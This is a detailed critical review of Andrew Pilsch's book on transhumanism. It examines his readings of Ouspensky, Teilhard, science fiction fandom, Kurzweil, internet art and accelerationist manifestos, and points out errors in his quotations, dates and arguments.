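Ouspensky preferred magic to science for these experiments. Science, he wrote, studies man "as he is", as a finished being, whereas magic treats him as a grain or a larva that should turn into something else. Pilsch adds the rhetorician William Covino's definition of magic as the social process of "inducing belief and creating community" through persuasive language. He then asks what transhumanism could be a science *of*, since its main object is the future, which nobody can observe. Karl Popper held that a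 scientific theory must be open to refutation, but when a date for the Singularity passes, believers can name a later one. Pilsch concludes that transhumanism works as magic does, by using shared will and language to bring about the world it wants (pp. 49–50).

A dated forecast can be refuted, however, even if believers respond by moving the date. Pilsch's example is also doubtful. He says in a note that Ray Kurzweil has put the Singularity about thirty years away since 1993, but the thirty-year forecast of that year seems to be Vernor Vinge's, which Bostrom quotes. More seriously, Pilsch offers a choice between a science that describes the world and a magic that changes it, which leaves out engineering. A researcher who wants to stop ageing does need to persuade people to pay for the work, but persuasion won't make the treatment succeed. Since Covino defines magic as a kind of persuasion,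 calling transhumanism magical adds little to calling it rhetorical.

Pilsch makes more use of Ouspensky's account of ecstasy. Ouspensky expected the main change to be emotional and thought ecstasy gives a foretaste of it that ordinary language can hardly describe. According to Pilsch, this explains why transhumanists seem naive when they promise ordinary lives inside a computer and unhinged when they promise bodiless supermen. He suspects they are trying to build "a mysticism without the mystical" (p. 61).

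### The detour through biology

Ouspensky also wrote that evolution is only ever "evolution of the few". This might seem to bring back the lone superman, so Pilsch turns to biology to avoid that conclusion (pp. 54–59). Biologists argue about whether the unit of selection, the thing that natural selection favours or eliminates, is a gene, an organism or a whole group.

Richard Dawkins argued that selection acts on genes and that any benefit to the group is a lucky by-product. In his example of elephant seals, 4 per cent of the males accounted for 88 per cent of the copulations. Ouspensky's higher minds, unlike the successful seals, tend to be crucified, stoned or burned. Pilsch therefore turns to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who pointed out that a trait that harms its owner can still spread if selection sometimes acts on groups. Darwin had seen the same puzzle in *The Descent of Man*. Brave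 men die young and leave few children, yet a tribe with many brave members will defeat its rivals. Pilsch then asks whether cosmic consciousness might itself be a unit of selection. He looks for an answer in the work of the biologist Bernhard Rensch, who in 1959 described the achievements of leading nations as fusing into one universal culture.

The argument fails at this last step. Cosmic consciousness is a state of mind, so it could at most be a trait that selection favours. Darwin's reasoning also requires several tribes, some of which lose, and a single universal culture has no rival. Altruism doesn't refute Dawkins either, since he says in a passage Pilsch quotes that selfish genes can programme an organism to sacrifice itself. Ouspensky thought human evolution "can only be conscious", which natural selection isn't. Pilsch himself finds the idea of countries as units of evolution alarming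 because of what it implies about nationalism and race. The digression does show that evolution needn't mean the triumph of individuals, but the claim that humanity could evolve collectively into a higher consciousness still rests on Loy and Ouspensky alone.

### Fukuyama and the bioconservatives

Chapter 2 opens in 2004, when the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, as Bostrom's reply of that year records. Pilsch thinks Fukuyama contradicted himself by calling the movement both a grave danger and "nothing more than science fiction taken too seriously" (p. 63).

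Fukuyama writes that it is "tempting to dismiss" transhumanists, but he then asks whether their basic idea is "really so outlandish" and answers that much of biomedicine already has a similar aim. Pilsch misquotes his phrase "strange liberation movement" as "strange libertarian movement". This changes the meaning, because Fukuyama was comparing transhumanists with civil rights campaigners and feminists.

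Fukuyama's main objection concerns equality. He argues that people have equal rights because we believe they share a human essence that matters more than their differences. He asks what rights people would claim over the rest if they became superior, and what would happen to countries too poor to take part. He adds that our good and bad traits are linked, since people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. Pilsch responds that a world of unequal classes of people sounds like colonialism or the Jim Crow South. It does, but Fukuyama makes much the same point when he recalls that women and black Americans "did not make the cut" in 1776, and he sees equality as something societies won slowly and could lose.

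Pilsch is better on the politics around the essay. In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension and stem cell research, to head the President's Council on Bioethics, and Kass brought in Fukuyama. Both men published books against human enhancement in 2002, and the council issued its own critique in 2003. Around 2004 Bostrom began to call such opponents "bioconservatives", an odd alliance of religious conservatives, environmentalists and critics of globalisation. In his 2006 State of the Union address, Bush asked Congress to ban "human-animal hybrids". Pilsch regards these years as the time when transhumanism became a matter for legislators as well as a subject of speculation. Bostrom noted that the two sides agreed on a good deal, including that technology might transform the human condition within the century; the bioconservatives mainly worried that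 it would succeed.

### Is science fiction serious?

Pilsch accepts the description of transhumanism as science fiction taken seriously, and argues that there is nothing wrong with that. His main opponent is Thomas M. Disch, a science fiction writer who had turned against his own field. Disch called the American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s a "national letter to Santa Claus" from boys who wanted invincible weapons and fast vehicles. When those boys grew up to be designers, they built cars that looked like rockets. Disch concluded that the rocket had always stood for the car, as a dream of complete physical freedom that industry could sell.

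The cultural critic Andrew Ross gives a political reading of the same period. The magazine editor Hugo Gernsback and his circle wanted ordinary citizens to understand technology and help direct it, a programme that Ross calls "critical technocracy". He admits that much of the fiction was naive and that companies such as General Motors took over its vision. But fiction, unlike a company, doesn't have to deliver what it promises, so writers can keep using it to call for a different society. Pilsch sides with Ross, and his best evidence is Anthony Boucher's 1942 murder mystery, *Rocket to the Morgue*. A character modelled on the writer Robert Heinlein gives a speech hoping that rockets will unite mankind, but he also fears new imperial wars and the exploitation of "subject native races" (p. 72). Disch's comparison of science fiction to a letter to Santa doesn't account for such doubts.

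### The Superman Boom

"Superman Boom" is Pilsch's name for a run of stories about genetically superior people in the late 1930s and early 1940s, especially in *Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell. He attributes the boom to disappointment with machines. General Motors had turned the technological utopia into an exhibit at the New York World's Fair, and Germany had used modern technology to serve fascism, so he argues that writers began to see human nature as the obstacle. This explanation is plausible, but Pilsch quotes no writer of the time who gives it as a reason for inventing supermen. The theme was also older than Campbell's magazine. Baetens (2025), in *Review of Before Superman*, discusses an anthology of superhuman stories from the "Radium Age", the editor Joshua Glenn's name for a neglected period after the pioneering work of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells.

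The central text is A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which Campbell began to serialise in 1940 (Pilsch wrongly gives 1939). Slans are telepaths, stronger and cleverer than the ordinary people who hunt them. After the police kill his mother, young Jommy Cross grows up looking for other slans. Pilsch notes that van Vogt describes Jommy's armoured car and his telepathy with the same relish, as if both were equipment, and so makes evolution appeal to readers much as earlier writers had made gadgets appeal to them.

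Van Vogt and Campbell also looked for ways to produce such people. Van Vogt took up General Semantics, Alfred Korzybski's system for reaching higher awareness by changing how we use words, and based *The World of Null-A* on it. In May 1950 Campbell published L. Ron Hubbard's Dianetics, another system for improving the mind. Van Vogt became treasurer of Hubbard's organisation and left when it turned into the Church of Scientology. In the editorial "We 'Must' Study Psi", Campbell compared psychic forces to a river that engineers should dam and use to light a city.

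Most of this evidence dates from after the boom it is meant to explain. Pilsch says that interest in superman stories was already cooling around 1943, but he dates *Null-A*, van Vogt's novel about General Semantics, to 1949, and Dianetics followed in 1950. *Surveying the Psi Boom in Postwar SF* likewise treats the fashion for psychic powers as a post-war development. General Semantics itself was older than the boom, since Korzybski had set it out in *Science and Sanity* in 1933.

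The critic Brian Attebery argues that the superman is the opposite of utopian, because he develops apart from other people and comes back as their leader, while in a utopia the whole society improves. Pilsch replies that the slans are a vanguard who point the way for everyone and need to organise. But he concedes that Jommy wants to use telepathy to control hostile minds, which is much closer to Attebery's reading. He also calls Attebery's article the only criticism of van Vogt, although Fredric Jameson has an essay on van Vogt in *Archaeologies of the Future*, a book Pilsch relies on throughout.

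### The fans who tried it

"Fans are slans" became a slogan among science fiction readers. In 1943 a group of them, including Al and Abby Lu Ashley, moved into a house in Battle Creek, Michigan, and called it the Slan Shack. That June the Ashleys' fanzine published a proposal for a Slan Center. Fans would buy a city block for between three and five thousand dollars and build homes around a shared hall with a library, a publishing office and perhaps a power plant. The fan Jack Speer estimated that nearly all fans belonged to the most intelligent quarter of the population. But Dal Coger, who was there when the plan took shape, wrote that nobody seriously believed they were mutants, and that they were probably "a bunch of misfits looking for a niche in society" (p. 89).

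Claude Degler believed that he and his fellow science fiction fans were a new kind of human, and he announced in a fanzine that "we are actual mutations of the species". He hitchhiked around the country founding fan clubs for his Cosmic Circle, offered members a camp in the Ozarks, and planned to breed a superior race. Raymond Palmer, the editor of *Amazing Stories*, thought this resembled Nazism and threatened to ban fans from his letter columns. Other fans quickly disowned Degler and expelled him from their organisations. Pilsch cautions that most of what we know about Degler comes from the people who expelled him.

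Pilsch blames Degler's fall for the end of the Slan Center (pp. 91–95). The scandal can't have helped, but Palmer soon softened his threat, and Pilsch himself connects the shared houses with the wartime housing shortage. The Ashleys moved to Los Angeles after the war. Perhaps the plan lapsed, as such plans usually do. Pilsch also hears an echo of Nazi slogans in the Ashleys' remark that "in union there is undoubted strength", but this is a very old proverb.

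Pilsch ends the chapter by asking why fans called the Ashleys level-headed and Degler dangerous. He borrows Nietzsche's contrast between Apollo, the god of measure and beautiful images, and Dionysus, the god of intoxication, in whose festivals people lose their separate selves. He associates the Ashleys' modest scheme with Apollo, and Degler's, like any real attempt to go beyond the human, with Dionysus. Pilsch also uses Lee Edelman's *No Future*, which attacks politics that justifies everything in the name of the Child and so keeps reproducing the present order. He places Degler among those who disrupt that order. But Edelman's disruptive figure is the person who doesn't reproduce, and Degler wanted "books for fan children" and a breeding programme, which makes him a very clear example of what Edelman opposes.

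Pilsch decides that Fukuyama was right "for the wrong reasons": transhumanism is science fiction, and we should take it very seriously (p. 102). But the history of the fans supports Fukuyama's reasons more than Pilsch allows. Al Ashley, one of the level-headed fans, thought that "the average fan enjoys intellectual superiority over the average man", and within months Degler declared a new race. Palmer's alarm at a super race is close to Fukuyama's question about what rights superior creatures would claim, which Pilsch never answers.

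## What do the chapters on suffering, art and politics add?

In chapter 3, Pilsch looks for a vanguard whose members go ahead of everyone else and get nothing for it, unlike Claude Degler, who wanted to lead a new and superior race. He finds this idea in the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, whom he contrasts with the transhumanists who promise that life beyond the human will be blissful.

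### The promise of bliss

Robert Ettinger pictured immortality as endless leisure, with winters on Pacific beaches and a year of listening to Bach and Mozart (p. 106). David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher and leading transhumanist, turned this sort of picture into a programme. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove all unpleasant bodily and mental experience from the living world over the next thousand years. He calls this "paradise-engineering", and the strand of transhumanism built on it is known as abolitionism. In 2010 he wrote that within a decade or two parents would be able to choose their children's variants of SCN9A, a gene that affects how much pain people feel.

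People who were always happy might never do anything. Pearce raises this problem himself, using the case of a rat that is wired up to stimulate its own reward system and does so for days. He proposes keeping the ups and downs but moving the whole scale upwards, so that it runs between degrees of well-being instead of from agony to joy. People would still prefer some things to others and act on their preferences.

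Pilsch calls the aim laudable and finds the argument about motivation compelling, but he thinks the abolitionists are in too much of a hurry. He borrows the philosopher Isabelle Stengers's figure of the "idiot", who slows others down by suggesting that there may be "something more important" without saying what. The idiot's opposite is the entrepreneur, who is open to whatever helps him advance but doesn't see the world he is helping to make. Pilsch illustrates the danger with Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), in which people suddenly freed from scarcity ask their visitors for food and guns but never for wisdom, and one turns himself into something half rabbit and half battle tank. The charge of haste is odd, however, because the abolitionist proposal he is criticizing has a thousand-year timetable.

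Pilsch's better argument comes from a dialogue by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, "Can Thought Go On without a Body?" A speaker called HE points out that the sun will one day die, and proposes to save thought by moving the mind's software onto hardware that doesn't depend on the earth. SHE replies that thinking is more than sorting data by rules, and that it begins in discomfort at something we haven't yet understood ("the unthought hurts"). A machine without this discomfort would have no reason to start thinking. Pilsch asks whether people who had abolished suffering would be in the same position (pp. 112–13).

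Pilsch concedes that Lyotard's pain is "different from" the kinds Pearce wants to remove, which undermines most of the argument. Pearce's raised scale could keep dips such as the discomfort of a puzzle, and nothing SHE says requires agony or depression. In a note, Pilsch complains that Pearce never considers whether pain might motivate people better than pleasure does (p. 220), although he has already quoted Pearce on that subject.

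Pilsch also suggests that HE's position may come from *The Physics of Immortality* by the physicist Frank Tipler (p. 114). This is impossible because Tipler's book appeared in 1994, several years after Lyotard's essay. Tipler imagines self-copying machines that spread through the universe, join into one vast computer and bring back the dead as simulations. Pilsch regards this as a version of Teilhard's vision that replaces the mysticism with mathematics.

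### Teilhard's singularity and Vinge's

Teilhard described the history of the earth as a succession of spheres. Matter in the geosphere, the world of rock and metal, grew more complex until it produced life. Life then covered the planet as the biosphere and grew more complex until it produced thought. Teilhard believed that thought was forming a third sphere, the noosphere, as railways, aeroplanes and radio waves joined minds across the globe. He developed the idea in Paris in the 1920s with the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the Russian geologist Vladimir Vernadsky. Each credited someone else with it, which Pilsch thinks fitting for a theory of collective intelligence (p. 117).

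The noosphere leads to what Teilhard called the Omega Point, a future moment when the universe becomes fully conscious of itself. Minds will then unite around a common centre that has its own distinct personality, and each mind will remain itself and be completed by the union. Pilsch says the nearest comparison Teilhard had was a Christian's relation to a personal God. He also takes the theory to imply that God doesn't yet exist and that humanity will create him, and says this is why the Catholic Church blocked publication of Teilhard's work while he was alive (pp. 128, 133). But in the 1916 essay that Pilsch quotes soon afterwards, Christ has already entered the universe and serves as its centre, so Teilhard can hardly have thought that God was still to come.

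Most transhumanists know a different singularity, the one that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described in 1993. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might appear in a computer, a large network, people closely linked to machines, or people with biologically improved brains. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030. He predicted that such minds would quickly make still better ones, and that human rules would cease to apply. Ray Kurzweil later built a movement around the idea. In this chapter Pilsch mentions Kurzweil only briefly, as a populariser of mind uploading and the Singularity, and once as an example of the individualism that Pilsch thinks replaced Teilhard's vision.

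Pilsch wrongly describes a singularity as the moment when an exponential function "explodes to infinity" (p. 120). If intelligence *I* grows exponentially, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, then *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), which is finite at every date. An actual singularity needs faster growth. If d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², for instance, then *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*), which becomes infinite when *t* = 1/(*kI*₀). Steady doubling, which Moore's law describes for transistors, therefore doesn't imply any particular date at which the old rules must fail.

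Bostrom wrote that Teilhard's ideas had not caught on with transhumanists or scientists, and he warned against answering large questions with mysticism. Pilsch replies that Teilhard wanted people to read *The Phenomenon of Man* "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". To show that it can be read this way, he borrows a distinction from Eric Drexler, a leading advocate of nanotechnology. Drexler says that scientists try to widen our understanding, whereas engineers look for designs that work. Pilsch classes most transhumanists as engineers, a third option that he left out in chapter 1, where he offered only science and magic. He counts Teilhard as a scientist because Teilhard widens our perception. But Drexler also says that scientists make precise predictions that a single failure can refute, and Pilsch admits that Teilhard makes none (p. 125).

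### A vanguard that suffers

Pilsch values Teilhard chiefly for what he says about who reaches the future and who suffers for it. Teilhard wrote that the way ahead would open only to "an advance of all together". While serving as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, he wrote that a person who accepts the cosmic life may have to be a soldier in the first wave of an attack, or "the fragment of steel on the surface of the blade that flies off". He ended *The Phenomenon of Man* by comparing the human story to "a way of the Cross". Pilsch concludes that the task of Teilhard's vanguard is to suffer for the future, not to be the first to own new technology (p. 135).

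This is why the vanguard doesn't depend on winner-take-all evolution. Its members may lose everything, and everyone shares what they gain. Pilsch had looked for a similar idea in Darwin's example of brave men who die for the tribe, but that example raises difficulties about units of selection, which Teilhard's version avoids.

Pilsch blames the loss of this idea on Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*. Pilsch says Huxley mistook Teilhard's "personality" for the refined intellect of outstanding individuals, and supports this by quoting Teilhard's description of personality as "a prison from which we must try to escape" (p. 129). The quotation is misleading, because Teilhard is reporting there how modern people have come to see personality, and he goes on to argue the opposite. Huxley was therefore right that Teilhard considered personality supremely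 important, though he may have missed how far Teilhard expected it to be shared.

Pilsch makes a similar mistake about elites. He notes that Teilhard uses the word only in a footnote, which allows that everyone might advance "only under the influence of a few". He argues that the French original plays the elite down further by putting the word in quotation marks and brackets (p. 132). But the French he quotes refers to the influence "et la conduite" (and leadership) of a few. The English translation omits the leadership, so in this respect the original gives the elite a larger role.

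Even if Pilsch is right about the vanguard, he hasn't shown that suffering should continue. Teilhard's soldier accepts pain for the sake of something else, and Pearce could agree that some people will have to suffer until nobody needs to. The image of the steel splinter is also uncomfortable in a chapter that criticises people who treat the world as material, because a splinter doesn't choose to fly off.

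Pilsch also claims Stengers as an ally of Teilhard, because she mentions "the point of convergence of all", which is how Teilhard describes Omega (p. 136). But in the sentence he quotes, Stengers warns against the temptation of "a peace intended to be final" that would make every difference an expression of that one point. She wants many divergent worlds, and her idiot's demand to slow down would probably apply to Teilhard as well.

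### Art that changes how people live

In chapter 4, Pilsch moves from what the future should feel like to what it should look like. Natasha Vita-More, an artist in the movement, published a "Transhuman Manifesto" in 1983 and revised it in 2003 as a statement on transhuman art. In the first version, she asked people to be transhumanist "not only in our bodies, but also in our values", and treated art as one of several ways to advance the cause. In the second, she put "art" in the title and added that "emotions are integral to our senses and understanding". Pilsch infers that the movement had neglected art and feeling in the twenty years between (p. 141). This is plausible, but two versions of one document are weak evidence for it.

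Vita-More wanted artists to help imagine a transhuman life. Shusaku Arakawa and Madeline Gins, two conceptual artists who turned to architecture, tried to build places where people would have to live that way. They believed that we learn to accept death partly from our surroundings, and that we could learn not to die by living in different ones. They called this idea "reversible destiny".

Arakawa and Gins's theory starts from "landing sites", the places where perception settles as a body moves through a room. Some landing sites register particular qualities, some fill in the gaps between them, and some give a sense of position. In a familiar room these hardly change, so we stop noticing how we live. A sloping floor disrupts them, and we have to work out again where we are and what our bodies can do. Arakawa and Gins built a park at Yoro in Japan with steep meadows that look flat, and a meditation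 garden that runs all the way around the inside of a concrete tube. They also imagined a house of very light material that would expand and contract with its occupants' breathing. In one of their dialogues, a doubtful client asks what research he would do there, and Arakawa answers that it would be on "what goes into being a person" (p. 145).

Pilsch admires them because, unlike most transhumanists, they don't wait for a technology to arrive. He says that they "embody" Vita-More's call, but by his own dates they began their first joint project in 1967, well before she published it. He also doesn't say whether an awkward floor could keep anyone alive. His summary, "to live forever is fundamentally to live different" (p. 146), quietly replaces their claim about death with one about habit. The new claim is more believable, but it gives up the one thing that made the project transhumanist rather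 than merely experimental.

### Kurzweil's rock

Pilsch's "transhuman inaesthetic" is a way of seeing life only as data, logic and mathematics (p. 148). Its mildest example is Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's 2016 candidate for US president. In an article on transhumanist art, Istvan praised Dan Brown's *Inferno* and the film *Transcendence* for making the movement better known, even though both are critical of it. Pilsch objects that Istvan treats art as marketing.

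The main example is a passage in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* about a rock. A kilogram of rock contains about 10²⁵ atoms, which are moving and exchanging electrons. Kurzweil counts this activity as computation, but considers it too disorderly to be useful. He estimates that if people could organise the atoms, the rock would become a computer that could store about 10²⁷ bits and perform 10⁴² operations a second.

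Pilsch thinks Kurzweil treats activity as computation, and use as use for humans, without saying so (p. 150). He compares this with Martin Heidegger's complaint that modern technology reduces everything to stock to be used on demand. He also draws on Edmund Burke, who called the sublime "the strongest emotion which the mind is capable of feeling" and found it in cliffs, mountains and the stones of Stonehenge, which make people feel small. Pilsch argues that Kurzweil can't feel the sublime because he recognises no limits. Pilsch finds an alternative in Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who imagined something like thought in all matter, including rocks, before anyone puts it to use.

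Pilsch is right about the two substitutions, and this is one of his best readings. The charge about the sublime is weaker, because a pebble that could compute faster than every computer on earth could plausibly inspire awe, and Kurzweil's dream of longer life starts from human frailty.

### Satellites and cats

Pilsch finds a better transhuman art among people who mostly don't call themselves transhumanists. In 2011 the British artist James Bridle began collecting images for what he called the New Aesthetic: satellite photographs, glitches, pixel patterns on real objects, and other signs that machines have changed how we see. Pilsch's most telling example is that people opening Google Earth for the first time look for their own house (p. 161), using something like a spy satellite to see what they already know. He pairs this with an essay by the science fiction writer Terry Bisson, whose mother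 grew up when a trip to the nearest city meant a night on a boat. Late in life, ill with Alzheimer's disease, she was being driven past the neon signs of her small town when she sat up and asked, "What happened here?" Bisson's answer was that the Singularity had happened and his generation had inherited it.

Pilsch makes a larger claim for LOLcats, photographs of cats with misspelt captions, which spread online from about 2005. He calls them "the chief symptom of an emerging global intelligence" (p. 173). His argument runs as follows:

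1. Writers from H. G. Wells to Arthur C. Clarke imagined that communications might join humanity into something like a single brain.
2. Most such writers expected this brain to be born adult. Clarke, in a 1961 story about a telephone network that wakes up, saw that it would first be a baby and would play.
3. LOLcats are a kind of play. Strangers make them together by following shared patterns of wording and image, and so build up a simple language.
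4. The cats are baffled by fridges, mirrors and snowboards. People who exchange the pictures are therefore exchanging pictures of themselves, lost among networks they don't understand.

The last step is shrewd, and it shows that the cute matters to Pilsch because it lets people look at their own confusion without fear. But steps two and three don't establish that there is a global mind. Strangers have long built up jokes, songs and proverbs together from shared patterns, and nobody takes these as signs of a new intelligence. Pilsch supports his idea that the cats escaped the market by quoting the novelist Lev Grossman, who wrote that "nobody's using it to get famous or sell anything. Yet." Pilsch should have paid more attention to the "Yet", which implies that people might later use the cats for fame or profit.

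Pilsch is also less critical of this art than of Kurzweil. He offers the New Aesthetic and the cats as examples of an evolutionary futurist sublime (p. 155), but Burke linked smallness and delicacy with beauty rather than the sublime, and a kitten in a refrigerator is unlikely to make viewers feel dwarfed. Pilsch also praises artists for recording how we domesticate our machines, though in the introduction he accused transhumanists of having domesticated a radical tradition.

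### From speed to acceleration

In the conclusion, Pilsch looks for a politics. He begins with FM-2030, who in the 1970s foresaw global electronic credit, the rise of multinational companies and people renting instead of owning. FM-2030 expected these changes to bring abundance, and thought that by 2010 nobody would care who watched their finances or their lovemaking. Pilsch thinks he was very good at predicting technologies but very bad at predicting their results.

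Accelerationists are less trusting. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term for French philosophers who hoped, after the failed uprising of May 1968, to break capitalism by intensifying it. In the 1990s Nick Land and his colleagues at Warwick University went further, and Land came to welcome a capitalism that no longer needed human beings. Noys thinks the whole approach is naive at best and dangerous at worst.

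Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek revived it in 2013 in "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They argue that Land confused speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but always within the same limits, and it now holds technology back. John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would work three hours a day. Williams and Srnicek argue that machines have since made shorter hours possible, yet work has spread into the rest of life and invention has narrowed to slightly better gadgets. They therefore want the left to free technology from the market and use it to win social conflicts, but say its members should "never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us".

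Pilsch calls the manifesto the first attempt at an evolutionary futurist politics (p. 176). His evidence is its complaint that gadgets hold back "human acceleration" and its wish to recover the dream of expanding "beyond the limitations of the earth and our immediate bodily forms". But the manifesto is mainly about work, planning and power, and most of the evolutionary ideas come from Pilsch.

The "Xenofeminist Manifesto", published in 2015 by the collective Laboria Cuboniks, suits Pilsch better. It addresses everyone who has suffered injustice in the name of nature, including queer, trans and disabled people and those who face discrimination over pregnancy or childcare. The xenofeminists reject nature as a guide: "If nature is unjust, change nature!" Unlike most radicals, who want to end alienation, they want more of it, because people who no longer feel at home in a supposedly natural identity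 are free to build another. They would abolish gender as a basis for power without abolishing the traits we now call masculine or feminine. They also propose practical steps, such as free and open-source medicine and wider access to hormones.

Pilsch admires their patience. They describe a slow change that spreads through society, which partly reconciles his conclusion about acceleration with the earlier chapter that praised Stengers for slowing things down, though he doesn't return to Stengers to discuss the conflict.

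### Collective self-mastery

Both manifestos use the phrase "collective self-mastery", and Pilsch ends the book by explaining it (pp. 198–203). Williams and Srnicek mean that a society should control its own development by working with probabilities, since nobody can predict the outcome exactly. They point to Cybersyn, a Chilean experiment in managing an economy by computer. Laboria Cuboniks mean that people should learn how memes and networks shape their desires and then use them to shape those desires deliberately.

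Pilsch adds Plato's *Gorgias*, in which Callicles thinks that the strong should rule and satisfy their appetites, whereas Socrates says that people must learn to rule themselves before they rule others, and that living well matters more than living long. Pilsch finds Callicles's view in Kurzweil's slogan, "Live long enough to live forever", because life-extending treatments are expensive and the best-placed people would get them first. He arrives at a definition in which people turn their own corrupt desires towards self-discovery, and so leave behind ways of moderating the same desires in others. He replaces Kurzweil's slogan with "live so that the future might live forever".

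In *An all-too-human future*, Sara Raimondi welcomes Pilsch's attempt to recover a political future from humanism but doubts that he has found the means. She objects that accelerationism "expands but does not fundamentally challenge" the conditions on which capitalism works. Pilsch can reply that Williams and Srnicek reject mere speed for this reason, and that he reports Noys's criticism of the earlier accelerationists at length. This reply shows that Williams and Srnicek don't want more capitalism, but not how anyone would separate technology from the companies that own it, so Raimondi's objection still stands as a practical one.

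She criticises Pilsch by quoting a remark from another book under review, that visions of the future count for nothing without "identifiable forces that bring them to effect". His text has a partial answer. The xenofeminists name the people they hope to unite and some of the tools they would use, and Pilsch follows the theorist McKenzie Wark in looking to scientific and technical workers as today's labour movement. But he names no organisation, and he doesn't explain why well-paid programmers and people who need hormones would act together.

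Raimondi finally argues that self-mastery depends on a reflective attitude that belongs to individuals, even when Pilsch calls it collective. Raimondi is right on this point, because the Socrates whom Pilsch quotes asks about "each individual ruling himself" and wants people to practise excellence before turning to politics. Pilsch could reply by pointing to his own words about "overcoming the limitations of all bodies and minds", and to Isaiah Berlin's view that Athenians understood mastery as a matter for the whole city. Cybersyn would have been a better example for Pilsch than Socrates, because people can only master an economy together.

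She is less fair about the aim. She writes that for Pilsch collective self-mastery alone can guarantee that humanity might live forever, and cites page 199. But on that page Pilsch quotes Kurzweil's slogan about living forever in order to reject it.
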